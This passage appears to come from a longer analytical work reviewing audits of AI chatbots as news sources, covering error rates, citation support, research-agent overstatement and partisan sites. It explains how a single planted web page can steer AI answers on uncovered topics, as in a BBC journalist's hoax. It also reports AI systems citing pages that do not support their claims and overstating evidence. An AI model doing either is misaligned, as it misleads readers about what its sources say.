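News is a harder test of search, because models cannot have learned today's events in training. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with search switched on over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote multiple-choice questions about details in that day's stories from six BBC services, including Arabic, Hindi and Russian, for a total of 2,100 questions. The right answer was whatever the BBC had reported. Gemini 3 Flash itself scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%.

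When the researchers switched search off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. The benefit of search was much clearer here than in 2022, when judges rated BlenderBot 3's answers no more true than those of a model without search.

However, the multiple-choice format makes these scores too high. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. The models without search got more than half right, presumably because general knowledge let them rule out some options. On one day in April, the researchers also asked the questions without the options. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average and by 11 to 13 points for the best systems, which would lower a score of 95% to between 82% and 84%.

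Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where the average score was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the researchers' own summary, the models understood Hindi, but their searches often missed the Hindi article and returned an English page on the same subject. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's article gave 7%, but a chatbot answered 10%, based on an industry website that gave 10% to 12%. The researchers counted this as an error, although differing from the BBC does not prove the answer wrong. Across all languages, 39% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and 33% because it answered from a different source.

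The researchers also altered one fact in some of the questions about the United States and Canada, as a user who misremembered a story might. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but on the altered ones Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%.

The best-known figure about AI and news comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. It reports a significant problem in 45% of answers, which is higher than any of the error rates above for ordinary questions. The news errors described earlier, such as ChatGPT's outdated answer about the pope, come from the same study. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions from their audiences, in 14 languages. Their journalists marked 2,709 answers on accuracy,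 sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant that the source did not have.

The 45% counts answers with a significant problem of any kind. Only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, which included misquoting people. Significant sourcing problems were more common, at 31%, and ranged from missing links to claims that the cited page did not support. Gemini had one in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants had one in 15% to 24%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would fall to about 34%. Significant accuracy problems were about equally common in all four, at 18% to 22%.

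The journalists decided for themselves which problems were significant, and some of their standards were strict. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a wrongly convicted man was exonerated, but the BBC had reported that they reopened it during his appeal. The BBC's journalist considered this unfair to the police and serious enough for an editorial complaint. Many readers would not have cared, though they might care more about Gemini's claim that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in the UK, when the new law banned selling and supplying them.

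The broadcasters also began each question by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Few ordinary users do this, and it gave the assistants more chances to wrongly attribute something to a broadcaster.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a larger test from May 2026, in which the start-up put 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other subjects to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. AI judges marked the 12,542 answers. Forum AI had adjusted these judges until they agreed with a group of experts 86% of the time. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Because the judges still disagreed with the experts 14% of the time, they cannot measure a rate as low as 9% very precisely.

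Answers about elections were worse. Nearly 36% had a factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it would welcome a chance to review the data. Forum AI also announced that 90% of election answers had failed, but that figure counts political slant and poor choice of sources as well as factual errors.

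### Why the figures differ

The gap between Oumi's 9% error rate and Forum AI's 30% may overstate the difference between the systems they tested, because the two counted errors differently. Oumi asked for one fact and marked only that fact, while Forum AI counted an answer as wrong if it contained an error anywhere. If 2% of statements are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer contains an error is 2% with one statement, 10% with five and 33% with 20. Forum AI's 30% could therefore come from long answers in which more than 98% of the statements are true. A chatbot that writes longer answers will also do worse on Forum AI's measure than a rival whose statements are equally reliable.

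The 30% figure counts every error equally, whatever its size. Many of the mistakes that Forum AI found were small, such as a share price wrong by a few dollars or a market date off by a day. Others could change someone's plans. For example, a Gemini answer gave the 2026 increase in Affordable Care Act health insurance premiums in Arkansas as 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%.

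Some questions are much harder than others. Leaving aside sourcing problems, the EBU and the BBC found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The figure was 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had kept changing as rescuers worked, and 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?", which calls for judgement as well as facts. An auditor can therefore raise or lower the error rate by choosing more of one kind of question. Some auditors deliberately look for weaknesses. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tests chatbots only on false claims that are already circulating, and 11 chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time.

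The accuracy of an answer can also depend on when the question is asked. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that it had recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial asking chatbots about fake content and false claims spreading online. This is a count of errors, not an error rate. Some chatbots gave correct answers a few days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others were still wrong after those articles appeared. Auditors who ask about a rumour on its first day will probably find more errors than those who wait a week.

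AI answers to the same question may vary even when the facts have not changed. Oumi's searches recorded Google's answers at one point in time, but Google can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query within seconds. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a project that measures such changes. Full Fact staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some chatbots gave outdated figures as current, presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, or contradicted their earlier answers.

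A user can't tell from an error rate alone whether asking again would help. A system that is wrong 9% of the time might always fail on the same 9% of questions, in which case asking again is useless. If it instead had an independent 9% chance of failing each time it answered any question, someone who asked three times and took the majority answer would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Real systems are presumably somewhere in between, and the audits that asked each question once cannot show where.

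Differences between audits can even reverse the ranking of chatbots. In the Stanford test in February, GPT-5 was the least accurate of the five leading models and Grok 4 was nearly the best. Forum AI found ChatGPT the most accurate chatbot and Grok the least. By the time of Forum AI's test, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-5.5, and Forum AI graded full written answers, whereas the Stanford test was multiple choice. Access to the BBC's pages may also have helped Grok in February. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its website without permission, but Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%. These results are not a good reason to choose one chatbot over another for other kinds of questions.

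Finally, the auditors have their own interests. The broadcasters want regulators to act and want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Oumi sells tools for building AI models, including the kind it used to check citations, and Forum AI's business is evaluating AI. These interests may influence which figure goes in the headline, though they don't make the figures wrong. Forum AI led with 90%, although its figure for factual errors in election answers was less than half that.

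### How far the 2025 figures still apply

The products in the EBU study have since changed a great deal. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. In the accompanying press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU mentioned plans to look for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published another round. It was still using the 45% figure when it called for new rules on AI at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

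The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, which gives some evidence of how fast such figures change. Between then and the middle of 2025, the share of answers to its questions with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The smaller fall could be due to chance, since the first round had 362 answers and the second had 237. The first round used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, so the improvement was larger than it looks if paid versions are better.

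Oumi's two rounds are more informative because both used the same questions. The error rate fell from 15% to 9% in four months.

The EBU's figures of 45%, and 20% for accuracy, are therefore probably too high for the same questions today, but nobody has measured by how much. The study is still a good guide to which questions cause trouble, since later tests have also found weaknesses with recent events and outdated facts. Forum AI's 2026 results show that errors were still not rare in long answers about current affairs.

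Users do not always get the newest model. In February 2026, GPT-4o mini was wrong on 31% of the Stanford group's questions, while the best model was wrong on 4%. That gap is much larger than the improvement in AI Overviews over the preceding months. None of these audits compared the free and paid versions of one product on the same questions, so they don't show how much worse people fare with a free version. They also don't give error rates for the models that companies released in the autumn of 2026.

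### What people would get right without AI

Whether 91% is a good score depends on how often people would find the right answer by other means. The Decoder noted that Oumi didn't measure this.

The other audits did not compare the assistants with people either. No study seems to have given the same everyday questions to an AI system and to ordinary people with a search engine, then marked both by the same rules. Nor has anyone made the same comparison with journalists. Journalists marked the answers in the EBU study, but nobody applied the five criteria to a matching set of answers or articles written by journalists. Some of those would surely have failed on context or sourcing too, and it is hard to judge how bad the assistants' 45% is without knowing the journalists' failure rate.

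The closest thing to a human score comes from SimpleQA's quality check, in which people whom OpenAI paid to train its models answered 1,000 of the questions. They scored 94.4%, compared with 91% for AI Overviews in Oumi's later test. Of the 56 answers marked wrong, 28 exposed faults in SimpleQA itself, and only 13 were clearly the trainers' own mistakes. In six of those 13, the trainer contradicted the source they had cited, so people misreport pages too.

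But this comparison favours people. OpenAI had removed questions on which two earlier trainers disagreed and deliberately kept questions that a model had failed. The trainers were also doing a job, while someone looking up the same fact on a phone might stop at the first plausible page.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) directly compares AI with search results, though on an unusual set of questions. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots failed less often than the ordinary search results, but the AI summaries above those results failed more often. Google replied that such searches are rare and that many of the supposed failures included useful context and links.

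NPR's standard for this comparison was lenient to both chatbots and search engines. A chatbot failed only if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass. A reader who opened only the top link might never see the good one, just as a reader might stop before a warning in the sixth paragraph of a chatbot's answer. The test compared what was on the screen and didn't measure what people would have believed after reading it.

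*Althea* (2026), an experiment on software that helps people check claims, reports that participants who searched for themselves judged 73.2% of claims correctly. In a later round with new claims, they got 77.1% right, while two groups that had used a chatbot got about 58%. These results are a reason to take ordinary search seriously as an alternative. But they don't provide the missing baseline for comparison with chatbots, because participants judged claims they were given, and no audit has tested chatbots on a comparable sample of everyday questions.

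A proper comparison would start with a random sample of real searches. Researchers would randomly assign people to a search engine with written answers, one without them, or a chatbot, and give everyone the same amount of time. Graders who did not know which tool each person had used would mark what that person believed afterward. The nutrition experiment by Mittal and colleagues had some of these features, but it tested what people had learned after eight days, not whether they had found correct answers to their own questions.

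## Whether the citations support the answers

Auditors can check an answer against a list of correct ones, but an ordinary user usually has only the links. Users can check an answer with these only if the linked pages contain what it states. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often the pages do. For Google's AI Overviews alone, their 2026 results range from under 60% of statements to almost 90%.

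### Recall and precision

The usual measures come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an audit by three computer scientists at Stanford University. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all statements about the outside world}}$$

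Obvious statements count too, and a statement without a citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of citations in the answer, and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{ps}$ is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

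Suppose a chatbot answers the parent's question about honey with three statements and four links:

| Statement | Cited pages | Statement supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies should not have honey before their first birthday. | Health service page with this advice; blog post on the vitamins in honey | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Honey can carry bacterial spores that make babies seriously ill. | Page on spores in honey; page on the illness these spores cause in babies | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
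| The advice includes honey on a dummy. | None | No | None to count |

Recall is 2/3 (67%) and precision is 3/4 (75%). The statement about the dummy is true, but the reader has no link to check it against.

A system can have high citation precision and low recall, or the reverse. An answer with ten statements and a single link, which supports the one statement it is attached to, has 100% precision and 10% recall. An answer that cited every page on the web for every statement would have high recall and almost no precision.

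Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023 and paid 34 people to judge the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Perplexity had the highest share of fully supported sentences, at 68.7%, and YouChat the lowest, at 11.1%. The share was also lower on essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam (44.3%) than on Google searches with a short factual answer (63.4%), probably because no page answers an essay question directly.

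The judges found answers more useful when they came from systems with less precise citations. The correlation was strong (−0.96), but it compares only four averages, which ranged from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5. The researchers explain this by saying that systems that copied their sources closely had precise citations but sometimes copied irrelevant text. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution that its sources supported but that did not answer the question.

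### Links that lead nowhere

A citation is useless if the link is broken or leads to the wrong page. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test by the Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University's journalism school. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Ordinary Google searches for the same excerpts returned the original article in the top three results.

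The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. In its responses to 200 of the queries, Grok 3 cited 154 links that led to error pages. Other tools linked to copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the originals. ChatGPT named the wrong article 134 times but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee better results. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner has such a deal with OpenAI.

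Few people use chatbots to trace quotations, and some of the publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites. But the tools could have reported when they could not find an article, and apart from Copilot, they rarely did.

Broken links now seem less common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses are fabricated. Audits that check whether citations support the answers often leave out pages that can't be opened, so their results may make systems that invent addresses look better than they are.

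### Two audits of AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues had a language model split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 single claims and compare each claim with the pages the overview cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, 84.6% directly and 4.4% in vaguer terms. The remaining 11.0% had one of three problems (the shares below add up to slightly more because of rounding):

| Problem | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
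|---|---|---|
| Missing from every cited page | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival. (The pages named other sellers.) |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. (It was due to loop around without entering orbit.) |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | Dan Levy's first feature film as director is from 2024. (Another page gave 2023.) |

The true share of unsupported claims may be lower than 11.0%, because the researchers' software did not read social media or video pages, which many overviews cite. About 60% of the missing or contradicted claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts caused a similar problem, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

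Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and found much weaker support. Google's overviews contained 24,060 statements, and the researchers could check 12,175 of them against a citation. HallOumi, a small model that Oumi built for such checks, classified 47.1% of those 12,175 as supported.

HallOumi was stricter than people. The researchers had human coders judge 100 of the statements. HallOumi accepted 76.1% of those that the coders considered supported and rejected 90.9% of those that they considered unsupported. If $s$ is the share that people would accept, HallOumi should accept $0.761s + 0.091(1-s)$ of all statements. Setting this equal to 0.471 and solving gives:

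$$s = \frac{0.471 + 0.909 - 1}{0.761 + 0.909 - 1} \approx 0.567$$

The corrected estimate is therefore 56.7%. Because it depends on only 100 human judgements, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%.

This figure covers only statements with citations. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation. Counting those as unsupported, as Liu's group did, would give a citation recall of about 40%, excluding statements whose cited pages the software could not read.

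Using the doctors' marking criteria, Agnoli's group also found that overviews better supported by their citations were no more accurate (the correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship). Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. One possible reason is that the model answers mainly from what it learned in training and finds pages to cite afterwards.

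The marking criteria may also explain part of this result, because about 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for omissions, which checking citations cannot detect. Still, the result fits Oumi's finding that citations did not fully support 56% of correct overviews.

### Why the audits disagree about support

Health as a subject does not explain the gap between 89% and 57%. Xu's group found that health claims had the best support of any category, at 94.8%, although its sample included only 74 health overviews.

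The kind of question matters more. About half of the searches in Xu's study were about sport, while the health questions averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation. Agnoli and colleagues report that HallOumi accepted 67% of statements in Oumi's test of short factual questions, 20 percentage points more than in their own test. But among their own questions, length and difficulty made little difference. HallOumi accepted 49.9% of statements answering the shorter questions and 52.2% of those answering the least complex.

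The two groups also had different rules for what counts as support. Xu's group compared every claim with all the pages that the overview cited, while Agnoli's group compared each statement only with its own citations. Suppose an overview cites the health service's page in its opening sentence, then cites the blog post on vitamins for a correct warning about honey that appears only on the health service's page. Xu's group would count the warning as supported, but Agnoli's group would not.

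Xu's group also left out advice, because they were collecting factual claims. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended. Agnoli's group counted this as unsupported, while Xu's software should have skipped it. Health answers contain many such instructions. Agnoli's group was more lenient in one respect, because they passed a paragraph or bullet point if half of its factual sentences had support.

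Different checking software can give different results even when the answers and the rules stay the same. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic checkers on the same set of answers to scientific questions. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker. On claims that people had already labelled, the strictest checker accepted only 25% of the supported ones. The most lenient accepted 90% of the supported claims, but also 46% of the unsupported ones.

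But both groups that audited AI Overviews tested their checkers against people. Xu's checker agreed with human judges on 98 of 100 claims, and Agnoli's group corrected for HallOumi's strictness. So differences in the questions and the rules probably explain more of the gap than the software does. Neither group applied both rules to the same overviews, so nobody knows how much each difference contributes.

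The health study's rule is more relevant to readers who check a sentence by clicking the link beside it. A supporting page that appears under another link is little help to them unless they open every link. Xu's rule is better for judging whether Google's software invents things, since a claim with the wrong link still has a source.

### How credible the cited sites are

Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited by AI Overviews were more credible than the ordinary results on the same page, while Agnoli and colleagues found that they were less credible. Most of this apparent disagreement comes from how far down the list of results each group looked.

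Xu's group used a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings of news sites. They repeated the comparison with different numbers of ordinary results:

| Ordinary results included | Average score of sites cited in overviews | Average score of ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
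| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The scores for cited sites vary slightly because each row covers a different set of searches. The overviews score clearly higher than the ordinary list only when the comparison includes the whole page of results. Half the links on that page go to social media and similar sites, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations. People mostly look at the first few results, and the ordinary list scores slightly higher than the overviews when only those are compared.

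Agnoli's group compared the pages cited in the overviews with the top five search results and also found a small advantage for ordinary search. They scored each page on six criteria, such as whether it shows a date or discloses its funding, and the ordinary results did better on four. The largest difference was that 64% of the ordinary results had a qualified author or came from a government or academic body, compared with 59% of the cited pages. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, supplied 8.0% of the top results but 4.7% of the citations. Commercial health sites such as WebMD and Healthline supplied a larger share of the citations than of the top results.

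Neither measure is ideal. Xu's group used ratings designed for news sites, which covered only 60% of the links in overviews and 49% of those on the first page. When the group used another measure, based on how news sites link to one another, the difference was no longer significant. The criteria for health pages are based on visible signs of care, which a careless publisher can also display. Overviews that cited higher-scoring pages were slightly more accurate when the pages were scored on one set of criteria and slightly less accurate when they were scored on the other.

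*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get into AI answers, mentions a study in which 71.4% to 86.3% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic.

### From claims to whole answers

An AI Overview contains about 13 claims on average. If each had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, the chance that an overview had at least one such claim would be:

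$$1 - (1 - 0.11)^{13} \approx 0.78$$

In fact, Xu's group found at least one in 58% of overviews. The other 42% were fully supported.

The real figure is lower partly because unsupported claims cluster. In 205 of the 7,491 overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims, and in 64 they supported none. These overviews contain many of the unsupported claims, which leaves fewer for the rest. Differences in length also lower the figure. If half of all overviews had 4 claims and half had 22, the average would still be 13, but independent errors would affect only 65% of them.

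Overviews that contained any unsupported claims had about 2.5 on average. A reader who spot-checks one claim in such an overview will probably pick a supported one and may wrongly conclude that the rest are fine. Checking the claim that matters most to the reader's decision is better.

### Research agents

Research agents write longer reports from more pages, so checking them takes more work. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as research agents on questions from a set of 130. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right subject. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims they were cited for. The researchers call this last figure factual accuracy, although it measures only whether the cited pages support the claims.

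The cited pages supported a smaller share of the agents' claims as the agents did more research. For GPT-5.4, the share was 79% when the researchers limited it to two uses of its search tools and 17% when the limit was 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The links kept working and stayed on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the cited pages would not have noticed the decline.

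The scoring may exaggerate the problem. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it, so an agent that wrote several sentences of its own and correctly cited a page for the last one would score badly. The checker also counted a claim as unsupported when the checker was uncertain. But an earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), also found citation errors in commercial research agents, with between 40% and 80% of citations accurate. It also warns that some AI search products list many sources that the text never cites, which makes an answer look better researched than it is.

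A claim may be unsupported because its citation was lost, not because the system invented it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems in which several AI agents divide the work. Some search and summarise, others write notes, and a main agent assembles the report. Information can lose its citation whenever one agent passes it to another.

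In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the three systems, 85% of the citation errors in final reports arose in the main agent. About 31% of these errors were statements that nothing in the agent's material supported. In the rest, the agent had supporting material but gave no citation, gave an incomplete one, or relied on notes that lacked citations. The researchers then told the agent not to use uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of notes. These changes raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points, which suggests that better engineering can fix some of the problem.

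A report can mislead even when every citation is real and relevant. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied conclusions that are stronger than the evidence behind them, which they call smoothing, in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. For example, one report concluded that a newer method of generating images looked more promising than its main rival. A paper it cited did find that people preferred the newer method's images, but the rival scored higher on another test in the same paper.

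Their software collected evidence for and against each conclusion from all the pages a report cited, then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). They consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions from two GPT-5.6 models scored 3 or more, as did 45% to 54% of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. These scores depend on an AI judge's view of how strongly a conclusion should be worded, so they are less certain than a check of whether a page contains a fact.

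The researchers think that agents would overstate less if they read more of what they cite. But GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and was still one of the two systems that overstated least, so reading habits cannot explain most of the differences in overstatement between systems.

### What a link tells the reader

Until someone opens the link, a citation is only weak evidence that the sentence beside it is true, though it is good evidence that a page on the subject exists. People tend to trust cited answers more, but in the health study they were no better than uncited ones.

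A reader who opens the cited page can check whether it supports the sentence. If it does, the reader can then ask whether the page itself is reliable, which lateral reading can help to answer.

The most common failure in AI Overviews was citing a page that doesn't mention the claim. Such a claim may still be true, but the reader has no evidence for it and should look for another source. If the page contradicts the claim, the reader should usually believe the page, since the system offered it as evidence.

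A reader who checks every citation can still miss a warning that the answer left out, because the answer has no sentence about it to check. The warning may be elsewhere on a cited page, so for a question about a baby's health it is worth reading the whole page, not just the passage that matches the answer.

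## How planted and partisan pages reach the answers

Some misleading pages that AI systems cite are only jokes or out of date. Companies, political campaigns and governments also publish pages that they hope AI systems will repeat. These pages work best on subjects that few others have written about.

### Why one page can be enough

Suppose a system answers from the five pages that best match a question. One matching page is false, $n$ others are reliable, and the search engine is equally likely to return any of them. If $n$ is at least four, the chance that the false page is among the five is $5/(n+1)$.

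| Reliable pages that match | Chance that the system uses the false page | Its share of the pages used |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.5% | One in five |
| 49 | 10% | One in five |
| 4 | 100% | One in five |
| 1 | 100% | One in two |
| 0 | 100% | The only page |

The question about honey for babies is like the top row. Many health authorities have published the same advice, so a false page would probably not be among the five, and if it were, the other four would contradict it. The last two rows are data voids. Real search engines prefer some pages to others, and a preference for established sites can keep a false page out, but only when there are other pages to choose from.

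In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a false page on his personal website as a test. It ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat and put him first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, according to Scientific American's interview with him, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* adds that Google's Gemini app repeated it almost word for word, but Claude did not. Google had recorded practically no earlier searches on the subject.

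Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then published a rival page that put her first, but the chatbot she tried to influence still named Germain. Germain thinks her single page failed mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then mentioned his claim, even though the BBC article explained that it was false.

### What the companies changed

The answers changed after Germain told the companies about his test and published the story. When Gizmodo tried the question, Google's overview said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. In late May, the presenter of On Point's episode *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* asked Google again on air. The answer described the hot-dog-eating title as a deliberate hoax and cited Germain. Germain told her that the false answer had lasted for weeks.

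It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from the companies and how much from the publicity, which had filled the void with pages about the hoax. Another of Germain's hoaxes, a made-up ranking of hula-hooping traffic police officers, suggests that publicity mattered. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for it during their conversation, an AI Overview described two of the invented officers as real, even though Google already knew about the similar hot-dog page.

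Google has also updated its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI responses in its search engine. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that Google considers this a clarification of rules it already enforced. On the day of the update, Germain found someone else using the same trick.

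Google and OpenAI pointed out that people don't ask who the best hot-dog-eating journalist is. But Germain also found AI answers that repeated a cannabis company's claim that its sweets had no side effects, and answers about hair transplant clinics and gold investments that came from the sellers' press releases. He cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. A fraudulent online shop could get into shopping answers in the same way, so it is worth looking for independent reviews before buying from an unfamiliar shop.

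### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has tested chatbots on false news stories since 2024. The stories in its first audit came from a network of 167 websites that posed as local newspapers. NewsGuard traced the network to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow. Sadeghi (2025), NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, reports in *AI and Data Voids* that ten chatbots repeated the stories in 31.75% of their answers.

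NewsGuard then repeated the exercise every month with new false claims. It sorted the answers into those that repeated the claim, those that declined to answer and those that rebutted it. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The table adds two months in between, from NewsGuard (2025) and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025):

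| Month | Repeated the claim | Declined to answer | Rebutted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the change to the arrival of web search. A chatbot that can look up today's news no longer has to decline questions about it, but it may find the false story. Over the year, the rate of false claims rose by 17 percentage points, nearly doubling, which was NewsGuard's headline finding. Rebuttals also rose, by 14 points, while refusals fell by 31. Among the questions chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%.

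The size of the increase also depends on which months are compared. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025, false claims would have risen by only two points. NewsGuard tested different claims each month, and some were presumably harder to check than others. The 28% that it reported in 2026 falls within the same range. The audits are good evidence that refusals fell as web search spread, but they don't show a steady trend in false claims.

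### Partisan sites that look like local news

Planted pages are not always false. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit, published in September 2026, of chatbot answers about the American midterm elections. Of the 168 answers from seven chatbots, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local news outlet, and only one answer identified a site as partisan.

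The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator, for instance, both covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media runs the first, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, runs the second. Readers couldn't tell this from the names. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet unrelated to The Alaska Independent, reported on who was behind both sites.

ChatGPT cited partisan sites in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%) and Grok in 7 of 24 (29.2%), with the other five chatbots in between. With so few answers per chatbot, smaller gaps may be due to chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had been publishing much more often, which would give a search engine more of their pages to find.

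NewsGuard's prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, so the 48.2% figure does not estimate how often such sites appear in answers about elections in general. It also does not measure accuracy, since a partisan site can report a candidate's policies correctly. But the reader loses information about the source's interests, one of the things Goldman thought a novice could use to judge an expert. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

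NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this problem. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings of news sites inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and it sells AI companies a product for blocking false claims. Pew Research Center reports that NewsGuard is also launching a news chatbot that uses only sources the company rates as reliable.

But NPR found much the same thing with different sites. Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reported in October that ChatGPT was citing a network of unknown origin. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) gives the details. When NPR asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as local news, but all 16 of its stories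 are about McCann. Nine similar sites each promote another Democrat in a close race. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected. Google's products did not promote it.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

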